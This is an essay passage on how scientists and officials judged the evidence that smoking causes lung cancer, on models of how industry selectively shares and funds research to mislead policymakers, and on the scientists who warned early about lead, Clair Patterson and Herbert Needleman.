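Fisher's scientific argument began with randomization. If a researcher rolls dice to decide who gets a treatment, nothing about the people can have determined who got it. Without randomization, a link between A and B might mean that A causes B, that B causes A, or that something else causes both. As an example, he recalled a colleague's observation that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. Fisher did not blame the researchers for being unable to run a randomized experiment on smoking, but he thought they had to make every effort to rule out the other two possibilities.

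He first suggested that early cancer might lead people to smoke, because lung tissue that is turning cancerous may be slightly inflamed for years, and people often reach for a cigarette when something irritates them. The timing makes this unlikely. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that more than 80% of adult smokers in the United States say they started in their youth. The irritation would therefore have to begin in teenagers who did not fall ill until their fifties or sixties. At most, the theory might explain why some people smoked more in the years before diagnosis.

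His other suggestion, that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, was more serious. He tested part of it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, reprinted data from colleagues in Germany and London:

| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
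|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Women in the London data, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Women in the London data, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |

An anonymous writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher replied that 27 of the identical pairs in the London data had been separated at birth or soon after, and that only four of those pairs differed. This was a good answer, and it supported his claim that genes influence who smokes. But he had no evidence that the same genes caused lung cancer, let alone that their effect was large enough to explain the difference between smokers and nonsmokers.

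Fisher also found an awkward result in Doll and Hill's data. They had asked smokers whether they inhaled, and 62% of the men with lung cancer said yes, compared with 68% of the men in the control group. He adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked and calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the cancer patients should have been inhalers, but the actual number was 399. He asked sarcastically why the researchers had not told the world that inhaling prevented lung cancer. He was also annoyed that they left the question out when they later wrote to some 60,000 British doctors, who would have known what inhaling meant.

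The complaint about the doctors was fair. However, Berridge notes that later research showed all cigarette smokers inhale, even if they do not realize it, so the patients' answers were a poor measure of how much smoke reached their lungs. The anomaly was also small. Taken at face value, the data show about a quarter lower odds of lung cancer for smokers who said they inhaled, whereas smokers as a whole got the disease at around nine times the rate of nonsmokers.

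Fisher made a plainer mistake when he argued that smoking could not explain the rise in lung cancer. His reason was that smoking had increased much more among women than among men over the previous fifty years, while lung cancer had increased faster among men. But lung cancer appears decades after people start to smoke, and most women had started later than men, so the increase among women was still to come.

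### Fisher and the tobacco manufacturers

Fisher was a consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which the British companies set up in 1956 to support research. A minister described him this way in Parliament on July 8, 1957, two days after his first letter appeared, but did not say how much the committee paid him (Hansard, 1957). Fisher's letters to the journal do not mention the position. Neither does the author biography in his 1959 pamphlet, which lists his medals and professorships and calls the work "fair-minded".

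Readers should have known about the connection, but it does not explain his view very well. He was applying principles he had taught for decades, and he had long believed that medical researchers neglected genetics. By his own account, he had decided in about 1952, before the committee existed, that the evidence was worth investigating but inconclusive. Berridge adds that he had libertarian views and criticized Doll and Hill only after the *British Medical Journal* supported discouraging people from smoking.

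The epidemiologist Paul Stolley is harsher in *When Genius Errs* (1991). He describes Fisher as a man with an axe to grind, who enjoyed smoking and disliked mass health campaigns. Fisher had also just retired, and his talks on cancer brought him a lot of attention. Stolley thinks Fisher strayed too far from his field and never tried to put all the evidence together. In *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*, Gelman (2022) reports that the historian Robert Proctor, a fierce critic of the tobacco industry, suspects Fisher was naive and did not set out to mislead anyone.

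The fee may have made Fisher slower to change his mind, but it probably did not create his opinion. He argued under his own name, published his figures and proposed ideas that others could test. Whatever his motives, his opponents still had to answer him on the science. Doll (2002) recalls first meeting Fisher when they debated the evidence before medical students at Cambridge.

### Berkson's objections

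Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, had different doubts, mostly about the cohort studies. He thought nonsmokers might be "biologically self-protective", which would make comparing them with smokers misleading (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

One version of this objection is that the nonsmokers who enrolled in a study may have been unusually healthy, so they would die less often at first, whatever smoking did. But healthy people gradually fall ill, so their advantage should shrink as the study continues. Instead, the link between cigarettes and lung cancer was stronger later in the follow-up than earlier. Another version is that nonsmokers have tougher constitutions for life. That advantage would not fade, but it would be a hidden factor of the same kind as Fisher's gene.

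Berkson also thought it odd that smokers died more often from so many different diseases, which made him suspect a general flaw in the studies. Clarence Little of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee took up this point in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (1960). This was worth checking, because a badly chosen comparison group can make smokers look worse on every measure. But such a flaw should make their death rates from most diseases look higher by similar proportions.

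The British doctors' study did not show this pattern. *Chronology of External Events* (1994), a timeline from the files of tobacco lawsuits, summarizes the study's second report, published in November 1956. The report found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twenty times the rate of nonsmokers. It found only a slight link between smoking and coronary thrombosis, and none between smoking and cancers outside the lung. Later research connected smoking with other cancers, but poor selection could not easily explain such large differences between diseases. Smoke also contains many substances, so there is no reason to expect it to cause only one disease.

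### How common the hidden gene would have to be

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 1959), six American researchers, including Hammond and Wynder, went through the objections one by one. These included better diagnosis, biased samples, inconsistent animal experiments and the fact that most smokers never get lung cancer. Zwahlen considers the hidden factor their most difficult challenge. They could not prove that no such factor existed, so they worked out what it would have to be like.

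Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. A share *p₁* of smokers carry the gene, and a share *p₀* of nonsmokers. Count the risk of a person without the gene as 1. The average risk among smokers is then (1 − *p₁*) + *p₁r*, which equals 1 + *p₁*(*r* − 1). The same calculation for nonsmokers gives 1 + *p₀*(*r* − 1). A researcher who knew nothing about the gene would compare smokers with nonsmokers and find this relative risk:

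(1 + *p₁*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p₀*(*r* − 1))

This number can't be greater than *r*, because the top of the fraction is at most *r*, its value when every smoker has the gene, and the bottom is at least 1. The gene must therefore raise the risk of lung cancer at least as much as smoking appears to.

The relative risk also can't be greater than *p₁*/*p₀* if the gene is more common among smokers. When the gene is extremely dangerous, nearly all the cancers in both groups occur in carriers, so the relative risk is close to *p₁*/*p₀*. The less dangerous the gene is, the larger the share of cancers that occur in people without it. Their risk is the same in both groups, which brings the relative risk closer to 1.

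With a relative risk of 9, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 15% of nonsmokers carried it, 135% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. Even if every smoker had the gene, the relative risk could not exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, however dangerous the gene was. A rarer gene could produce the right number, but only under demanding conditions:

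| Nonsmokers with the gene | Smokers with the gene | How much the gene must multiply the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 100% | 81 times |
| 5% | 90% | 19 times |
| 1% | 50% | 21 times |

Cornfield and colleagues considered a relative risk of lung cancer of about 60 for the heaviest smokers. For the gene to explain that, it would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among nonsmokers, so fewer than 2% of nonsmokers could carry it. Fisher had defended his theory by pointing out that people with blood group A were more likely to get stomach cancer. That genetic effect was real, but it raises the risk by only about a fifth.

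The calculation does not rule out a gene that explains a small part of the difference, or Fisher's other theory, that early cancer leads to smoking. It was valuable because it specified what another cause would have to be like, so anyone who still preferred the gene theory now had to find a gene that fit that description.

Zwahlen compares the rest of their reasoning to a modern method for combining evidence. Researchers estimate how many times more likely each finding would be if smoking caused cancer than if it did not, then multiply the estimates for independent findings. If five such findings were each three times as likely under the smoking theory, together they would favor it by 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

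The findings do have to be independent. Fisher had complained, with some justification, that nineteen studies confirming Doll and Hill were "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". But by 1959 the evidence came from patients' memories, healthy people followed over time, former smokers and mice, and no single flaw was likely to affect all of these in the same way.

### Why British ministers hesitated

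British officials had to decide what to tell the public during this dispute. Sir John Charles, the government's chief medical officer, wrote in February 1953 that he was looking for evidence that was not "purely statistical". In November a panel of statisticians advised the government that the link was real, with a "strong presumption" that smoking was the cause. The government's cancer advisers then recommended warning young people about the risk.

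In February 1954 the minister of health, Iain Macleod, told Parliament that smoking and lung cancer were connected, but that the connection was not a simple one. He called for more research and promised no other action. Berridge recounts that Macleod chain-smoked through the press conference that followed.

Ministers and officials gave several reasons for holding back, including concern that warnings would frighten the public. In a 1953 debate, the Conservative MP Harmar Nicholls warned of "cancer phobia", and many people at the time believed that dread of the disease could be worse than the disease. The Ministry of Health also worried that frightened people would put extra demands on the new National Health Service.

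Others thought smoking was none of the government's business. R. A. Butler, a senior minister, wrote in May 1956 that lung cancer was not like tuberculosis, which spreads from person to person. He did not want the government to advise people on their "personal tastes and habits" when the evidence of harm was inconclusive.

The central government also relied on tobacco tax, which had supplied 16% of its revenue in 1950. Macleod wrote to a Treasury colleague that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". In April 1956 Harold Macmillan, then in charge of the Treasury, wrote in his diary that if people believed smoking would give them lung cancer, "it's the end of the Budget!" A month later he approved of the minister of health's forthcoming statement and hoped it would not stop people smoking. The top civil servant at the Ministry of Health thought it best to keep the subject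 "as quiet as we are allowed to".

The ministers were even more nervous about air pollution. In 1957 the Medical Research Council planned to say that dirty air might cause up to 30% of lung cancers. A cabinet committee objected that this gave pollution unwarranted prominence and asked the Council to reconsider the passage. The published statement gave no percentage and called pollution's role relatively minor. The committee had a scientific reason, since Doll and Hill had found little difference in lung cancer between nonsmokers in London and in the countryside. But it also knew the figure would cause political trouble so soon after Parliament had passed a clean air law that many people considered too weak.

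Berridge rejects histories that divide the people involved into heroes and villains. She is right that smoking was a normal part of life and that few officials were used to statistical evidence about diseases that develop slowly. Bradford Hill himself kept cigarettes in his office because he thought it impolite not to offer visitors one. But the private letters show that tax revenue, which has no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer, affected what ministers told the public.

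In June 1957 the government finally accepted the Council's conclusion, but it left local authorities to inform the public. According to an article in the Atlantic Monthly, these authorities spent £3,624 on educational material about smoking between 1956 and 1960. The tobacco industry spent £38 million on advertising over the same period, more than 10,000 times as much. Fisher had feared a huge publicity campaign at public expense, but none took place.

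### When the doubts stopped being reasonable

Most of these doubts were reasonable in 1950. The best evidence came from sick people's memories, air pollution was a plausible alternative explanation, and no study had yet followed healthy smokers. Mattison and Schneider could fairly say that nobody had proved the case, but they had no good grounds to conclude that moderate smoking was harmless.

The cohort studies, which published their first results in 1954, recorded people's smoking habits before they fell ill, so the findings did not depend on patients' memories. The doctors' study of November 1956 found that the risk rose steadily with the amount people smoked, and that among former smokers it fell further the longer ago they had quit. Fisher replied that any theory that explained the main link would explain these facts too. The gene he proposed might account for a lower risk among quitters,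 if people without it found it easier to stop. But people's genes do not change when they quit, so he needed another assumption to explain why the risk kept falling.

Historians disagree about when the scientific argument ended. Allan Brandt has testified that scientists reached a consensus by the mid-1950s and that the companies kept the controversy alive afterward. Colin Talley and colleagues describe a legitimate dispute that lasted until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Historians on both sides have ties to the lawsuits over smoking. Brandt was a witness against the companies, while Talley and one of his coauthors had worked for the industry's law firms but later withdrew their support for the industry's legal positions.

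Separating the case for a warning from the case for a final verdict resolves part of the disagreement. A warning was justified by the end of 1953, when the British government's experts suspected that smoking caused lung cancer and wanted young people to know. Butler could still call the evidence inconclusive in May 1956, but that was no reason to keep quiet about it. By the summer of 1957, after the doctors' second report and the Medical Research Council's statement, ministers had no good scientific reason to avoid a national campaign. By the end of 1959, after Cornfield's reply, it was no longer reasonable to doubt that cigarettes were a major cause of lung cancer. Many details remained uncertain, including how smoke caused the disease and how much air pollution contributed.

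An official could admit such gaps and still warn people. In July 1957 John Heller, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, gave an interview that appeared as U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957). It included the line "We don't know why people get lung cancer", but also put a heavy smoker's chance of getting the disease at about one in ten. The two statements were compatible, and a smoker deciding whether to quit needed the second more. British cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1971.

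## How selected true results mislead careful readers

Fisher, Berkson and Cornfield had all read the studies they argued about. Most smokers and officials had not, and relied on journalists, advisers and company pamphlets for the results that mattered. Whoever selects those results can mislead a careful reader without saying anything false. The philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) to find out how badly this selection can mislead readers.

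### Scientists, a policymaker and a propagandist

The scientists in the model choose between two actions, A and B, such as an old medical treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that A works half the time, but nobody knows whether B works slightly more often or slightly less often. B is in fact better, and in many of the simulations it works 55% of the time.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who put the chance above 50% try B a fixed number of times in each round, while the others stay with A and learn nothing new about B. The scientists share their results with their neighbors on a network. In one version everyone hears from everyone else, and in another they form a ring and each hears from only two neighbors. A simulation ends when they have all settled on A or are all more than 99% sure that B is better.

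The policymaker runs no experiments, listens to some of the scientists, and starts out doubtful about B. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants the policymaker to prefer A, but never invents or alters a result. The policymaker treats whatever the propagandist sends as ordinary evidence.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief given new evidence. Since B's success rate must be either 55% or 45%, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. Only the difference between successes and failures matters, so a study with four successes and six failures divides the odds by 1.22 twice. Someone who had thought B 50% likely to be better would now think it 40% likely.

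### A worked example

Suppose scientists run 100 honest studies of B, with ten trials in each. By chance, about 26 will have four successes or fewer, 23 will have exactly five, and 50 will have six or more. Someone who read all 100 would see about 550 successes in 1,000 trials and conclude, at odds of roughly 500 million to one, that B was better.

Suppose a reader sees only the 26 studies that favor A. Those studies contain about 91 successes in 260 trials, a success rate of 35%. A reader who started out 50% confident that B was better would be down to 12% after five studies with four successes each. After all 26, the odds would be about six million to one that B was worse. Every study is genuine and the reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader has mistakenly treated the 26 studies as a fair sample of the research.

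Larger studies make this harder. With 100 trials, only about 13% of honest studies have fewer than 50 successes, and those average 47. One such study is more persuasive than a small one and would lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 23%. But ten studies of that size, which use the same 1,000 trials, produce only 1.3 misleading results on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

### Running many small studies

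The propagandist has two ways to get hold of such results. One, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production, is to pay for honest studies of B and publish only the ones that favor A. More money buys more studies and so more results to publish, but the size of the studies matters too:

| Trials per study | Studies that favor A | Published, out of 1,000 trials | Success rate the reader sees | Trials needed to cancel one honest ten-trial study |
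|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 450 studies | 0% | 2 |
| 10 | 26% | 26 studies | 35% | 13 |
| 100 | 13% | 1 or 2 studies | 47% | About 120 |

The last column follows from the updating rule. An honest ten-trial study has, on average, one more success than failures, so the propagandist needs enough published failures to offset that extra success.

Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist always does best by splitting the available trials into the smallest possible studies. In one set of simulations, ten scientists ran ten trials each per round, and the propagandist could run 50. If all the scientists are testing B, they produce an average of ten more successes than failures per round. With 50 single-trial studies, the propagandist can report about 22 failures, which outweigh that surplus even though the propagandist ran half as many trials as the scientists. Five ten-trial studies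 would yield a surplus of only about four failures, which isn't enough.

Against this method, a policymaker is always better off with more scientists at work, because their honest results dilute the propagandist's.

### Publicizing other people's studies

The other method, selective sharing, doesn't require the propagandist to run any experiments. The propagandist searches the independent scientists' results and passes on the ones that happen to favor A. The policymaker still hears directly from some of the scientists, so the policymaker's conclusion depends on which source provides stronger evidence.

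For ten-trial studies at a 55% success rate, each scientist the policymaker hears from adds an average surplus of one success. Each scientist in the whole field, heard or not, also gives the propagandist a misleading study 26% of the time, with about three more failures than successes. That averages out to 0.79 failures per scientist. The policymaker must therefore hear from at least 79% of the field for the truth to win on average. The same calculation for other cases shows how much depends on the size of the studies and of the effect:

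| B's success rate | Trials per study | Studies that favor A | Share of scientists the policymaker must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 41% | Even all of them is not enough |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 3% |

These figures count a study twice if it reaches the policymaker from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this because people give repeated evidence extra weight in real life. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over well-connected policymakers. In the ten-trial case, the 79% fell to 44%.

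A larger scientific community can make it easier to mislead policymakers with selected results. A policymaker with time for five scientists hears from most of a field of six but only a quarter of a field of twenty. The other fifteen also produce some misleading results, which gives the propagandist more to collect.

The network also matters because it affects how long the scientists take to agree. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier found that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues are less likely to settle too early on the wrong answer. But slow agreement also leaves more time for propaganda. When B worked 55% of the time and studies had five trials, policymakers did better if the scientists were fully connected and agreed quickly. When B worked 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, the honest evidence outweighed the propaganda, and policymakers had more time to learn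 from it if the scientists were connected in a ring and agreed slowly.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the more effective method, particularly when the field is large and its studies are small. It is also cheaper, and critics can't dismiss the studies as industry-funded.

### Equal room for both sides

In another version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist and is the policymaker's only source. To be fair, the journalist reports one result that favors B and one that favors A in each round, repeating an old result if there is no new one for a side. American broadcasters worked under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987.

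Weatherall and colleagues compared this journalist with one who reported two results at random and one who reported everything. Balanced reporting never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than the other two approaches did, and it often made them much less accurate. Policymakers still moved toward the truth, because results that favor the better action are a little stronger on average, but they moved slowly. In the ten-trial example, a balanced pair of studies shifts belief only about a quarter as far as a random pair.

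A later model is more favorable to balance. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) simulated readers learning about something measurable, such as the severity of hurricane seasons. In the model, balanced journalists gave equal space to values above and below what the public considered normal. If the public's idea of normal was out of date, this pulled readers back toward the outdated figure. But when journalists also exaggerated, or covered only extreme events, balance corrected some of the distortion. Balance can therefore be useful when the press is sensational, though accurate reporting would be better.

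### Choosing which scientists to fund

A company can also influence which studies exist. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard was wary and wanted to test whether the drugs helped patients live longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth instead measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

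Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth, who published many papers, wrote textbooks and advised the government's drug regulator. When another researcher they funded, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, they canceled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the companies' drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before he took the companies' money, so it had not corrupted him in the way conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent.

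Holman and Bruner model this process with 20 scientists who test whether a drug that works 45% of the time is better than no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The scientists' methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. A company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods make the drug look better. Those scientists then have more influence on their colleagues and train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. The more the company spends, the less likely the community is to reach the right answer. If all the scientists use the same method, the company cannot favor one method over another, and the effect disappears. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that drug approval rules protect research partly by narrowing the range of methods.

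In the model, public money did not necessarily help. A public agency that funded the most productive scientists mostly rewarded those the company had already made productive. The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded work.

In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) objected that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows from the start how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company could. In their own model, the company has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists to fund. It still shifted the consensus, and again did so more easily when methods were more varied. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect but did not always prevent it. The paper did not compare random funding with funding by merit, so the case for research lotteries is promising but incomplete.

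They also cite reviews of medical research that fit this explanation. Industry-sponsored studies are more likely to favor the sponsor's product, yet their methods do at least as well on standard checks as those of independent studies. Selection could produce that pattern, but so could choices the checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a poor dose of an old one.

### True research on other causes

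In all these models, the misleading studies are wrong about the product itself. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) shows that a company can also benefit from research that is right about something else. Its main example is Coca-Cola, which paid for research on exercise and obesity. Suppose a reader thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks cause obesity and 40% likely that inactivity does. When the reader learns that obesity has risen, the figure for sugary drinks should rise to about 77%. If good research then establishes that inactivity is a cause, that figure should fall to about 63%, because less of the rise in obesity is left for sugary drinks to explain.

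The reader's belief of 63% is reasonable given that evidence, but someone with an interest in the answer decided which cause the reader would learn about first. The effect also depends on how the causes combine. If each multiplies the risk from the other, learning about one is no reason to doubt the other.

### What readers and funders can do

Weatherall and colleagues advise policymakers to consult as many scientists as they can, and to be suspicious when someone keeps citing the same few studies. Simply discounting distrusted sources is riskier, because other models show that it can split a community into camps that never agree.

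Knowing how many studies were run would help even more. The reader who saw 26 studies concluded that B was worse, at odds of six million to one. If that reader learns that there were 100 studies, and that the propagandist published every one that favored A, the reader can infer that the other 74 each had at least five successes. The odds then become about a million to one that B is better. A public register that lists studies before anyone knows the results makes this correction possible.

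Funders can pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and universities can give researchers credit for solid work that finds no effect. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body collect industry's research money and decide who receives it, perhaps partly by lottery. They also suggest requiring companies that publicize research on other causes to mention the evidence about their own products. But companies would try to influence the public body, and free speech law limits what a government can make them say.

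### How well the models fit the history

Some of the tobacco record closely matches the model. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research. Its staff also kept up with new studies, much like the model's propagandist, who sees every result.

The model of selective sharing works best for small effects, and the effect of smoking on lung cancer was very large. Even the lowest relative risk in the Surgeon General's cohort studies was 4.9. With few contrary results to share, the companies had to rely more on disputing the methods and pointing to other causes. For example, the committee publicized the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The model fits the later dispute over second-hand smoke better, because a true relative risk of around 1.16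 will produce plenty of studies that find no effect.

Selection explains the leaded gasoline case less well. There were few independent studies to choose from, and Kehoe published results that counted against him. His contaminated control groups biased every comparison in the same direction, so even a reader who saw all his data could have been misled. Holman and Bruner's model fits better because it includes methods that favor one answer and a sponsor that keeps paying for them.

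The policymakers in these models also want only the truth, whereas British ministers had tobacco revenue to protect. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave money to politicians. They argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the companies' use of science delayed action. It probably contributed to the delay, but a model can't show how many years it added.

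Independent scientists in the model can always test B. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that this is often impossible with social media and AI because the companies control the data. They also compare the statistical standards used in research on Meta's platforms. One company study of benefits to well-being accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. Research on possible harms around the 2020 US election used stricter standards. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. That result had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, but the researchers judged it not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested. Such corrections are good practice, and the teams may have had good reasons for using different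 standards. But a reader who compared only the conclusions would not know that the standard was looser for benefits than for harms.

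## What happened to scientists who warned early

Scientists can lose contracts, grants and jobs over what they publish, a risk these models leave out. Clair Patterson, Herbert Needleman and Stanton Glantz all said that an industry had tried to punish them for reporting harm or studying its politics. Much of what writers repeat about them comes from their own accounts, so it matters which parts other records support.

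### Clair Patterson

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper in a letter dated April 16 of that year, which Needleman quotes at length. Kehoe advised the journal to publish the paper, partly to show its author's faults, and guessed that Patterson was a "brash young man" or a "passionate supporter of a cause". This was mild retaliation, because Kehoe could have recommended rejection.

The more serious allegations come from a letter that Patterson wrote to Needleman in August 1992, about 27 years after the paper. Patterson said that a group from Ethyl visited him and tried to "buy me out" with research money that would produce results the company liked. He answered with a lecture, predicting that scientists would one day show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterward the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute, an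 oil industry association. He also said that some Caltech trustees went to his department chairman and tried to get Patterson fired.

Patterson was probably right that he lost the contracts, but the reasons are harder to establish. An oil industry association had an obvious motive to stop paying him and no duty to continue. The Public Health Service did have a duty to the public, but agencies end contracts for many reasons, and Needleman's only evidence of retaliation is the timing. The approach to the department chairman would be the worst of these acts, but Patterson is the only source for it, and Caltech did not dismiss him.

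Patterson's exclusion from an important committee is better documented. In 1970 the EPA paid for a study of airborne lead by the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's staff chose the committee largely by asking people they knew. They passed over Patterson. They also passed over John Goldsmith, who led epidemiology at California's health department, and Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth, who had studied low doses of lead over several generations. A staff member told a reporter that Goldsmith and Schroeder might disrupt the committee's work.

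Kehoe became a consultant to the committee, along with a colleague from his laboratory, three scientists from DuPont and one from Ethyl. One of the DuPont scientists drafted the section on lead alkyls, the family of compounds that includes TEL. When other scientists complained, an Academy official replied that experts served as individuals and did not represent their employers. That rule is reasonable, but by the same reasoning Patterson could presumably have set aside his opinions and served too. Needleman does not claim that any company asked the Academy to exclude him, and the staff may simply have wanted to avoid conflict on the committee. The committee's 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter added to the lead in people's blood. The industry publicized this as a finding of safety.

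The Academy appointed Patterson to its next lead committee, which reported in 1980 and printed his dissent as a separate chapter. That same year, according to Mielke (2016), in *Lead Risk Assessment and Health Effects*, he predicted that older American cities would be found "more or less uninhabitable" because of lead residues. Lead in city soil is still a hazard, but this prediction went too far. His measurements did not depend on it, but anyone who wanted to call him an alarmist could quote it.

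### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Needleman, a physician then at Harvard, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who seemed well. Teeth store lead for years, so he collected children's shed baby teeth. In 1972 he had reported that the teeth of inner-city Philadelphia children contained more lead than those of suburban children.

For the 1979 study, he and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 first and second graders in the Boston area, then tested 58 with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels. Comparing the two extremes makes a difference easier to detect in a small sample, but it shows little about the children in between.

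The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and of speech and sound processing. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) reports that none of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers, who rated the larger group, also described more behavior problems in children with more lead.

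A four-point difference matters across a population. IQ scores average 100 by design, with a standard deviation of 15. If the average fell to 96 and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to about 4.2%.

### The misconduct charges

About six months after Needleman's study appeared, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization, an industry group, asked for the data. Needleman explains in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992) that he refused because he had seen industry technicians distort good data, though he shared his own with other scientists. His suspicion was understandable, but the data behind a study that influences national policy should be available to hostile readers too.

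Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, criticized Needleman's study in a 1981 journal article. She had earlier linked lead to lower IQ in preschoolers, but after following the same children into first grade she thought any effect was minimal. She acknowledged to Education Week (1992) that a lead industry group later funded her research with about $60,000 a year for about six years. By Needleman's account, the grants began after her 1981 paper, so they do not explain why she first doubted his work.

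The EPA's scientific advisers examined the criticisms in the 1980s. According to a passage Needleman quotes, they first recommended new analyses, and accepted his finding after those confirmed it. Needleman's own statement that they settled the matter in his favor is true only of the outcome.

In 1990 Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, agreed to testify for companies that the federal government was suing over lead pollution in Utah. They spent two days in Needleman's laboratory examining his printouts. After the case settled for $63 million, they accused Needleman of misconduct in a complaint to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Needleman says the lawyer who forwarded it belonged to a firm that had represented Ethyl and DuPont. Ernhart refused to tell him who was paying her legal bills. The accusers' ties to the industry are clear, but Needleman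 produces no document showing that a lead company asked for the complaint.

NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman now worked, to look into it. According to Newsweek's *Lead Lies and Data Tape*, a preliminary panel found in December 1991 that he had not fabricated, falsified or plagiarized anything. It blamed "a lack of scientific rigor" for problems in how he had selected children and called his statistical model questionable. But it could not rule out misrepresentation, so the university began a full investigation.

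The university planned to hold closed hearings. Needleman sued to open them, the faculty voted unanimously to support him, and nearly 400 scientists signed a petition. The university gave in and opened the hearings. Scarr had told a lecture audience that the data had been "massaged, to put it mildly", but at the hearing in April 1992 she agreed that she had no specific charge of misconduct. In May the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

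The federal Office of Research Integrity accepted that verdict in 1994 but found errors in the work. Its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) describes an unnamed case that matches Needleman's. The researcher had inaccurately described his procedures and misplotted three points on a graph that supported his hypothesis. The office backed the university's recommendation that he correct the description and give any interested scholar the complete data. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reported that Needleman had "misrepresented" his work, a word that sounds much closer to a finding of guilt.

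### Did the result survive the criticism?

Three of the statistical criticisms were reasonable, and researchers could check all of them:

| Criticism | How it could produce a false result | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Needleman excluded about 100 children | Dropping children who did not fit the theory would exaggerate the effect of lead | Joel Schwartz of the EPA put the children back in, and the conclusion held |
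| He left age out of his model | If the groups differed in age, its effect could pass for an effect of lead | IQ scores already adjust for age; Schwartz added it anyway and got nearly the same result |
| He ran many tests | About one test in 20 looks significant by chance | Nine of 11 teacher ratings were significant; chance alone would usually produce none or one |

The last comparison somewhat overstates the case because the 11 ratings were not independent. A teacher who rates a child poorly on one item will often rate the child poorly on others. Still, chance is a poor explanation for nine of the ratings together with the lower IQ scores.

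Needleman's computer code shows that he applied the same exclusion criteria to every child, but not that he chose them in advance, as he claimed. The code left out children with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or another language at home. However, Hugh Pitcher, who had analyzed the data at the EPA, said the exclusions came before the researchers knew the children's IQs. Schwartz's reanalysis is better evidence, because if the result holds with the excluded children added back, it doesn't matter when the criteria were chosen.

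Schwartz had done prominent research on the harm from lead, so he was not a neutral judge. The best support for the 1979 study came from research on other children. By 1992 Needleman counted more than 12 replications, and Schwartz told Newsweek that the EPA no longer even used the original study. LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that linked blood lead of around 10 µg/dL to problems with children's growth and learning.

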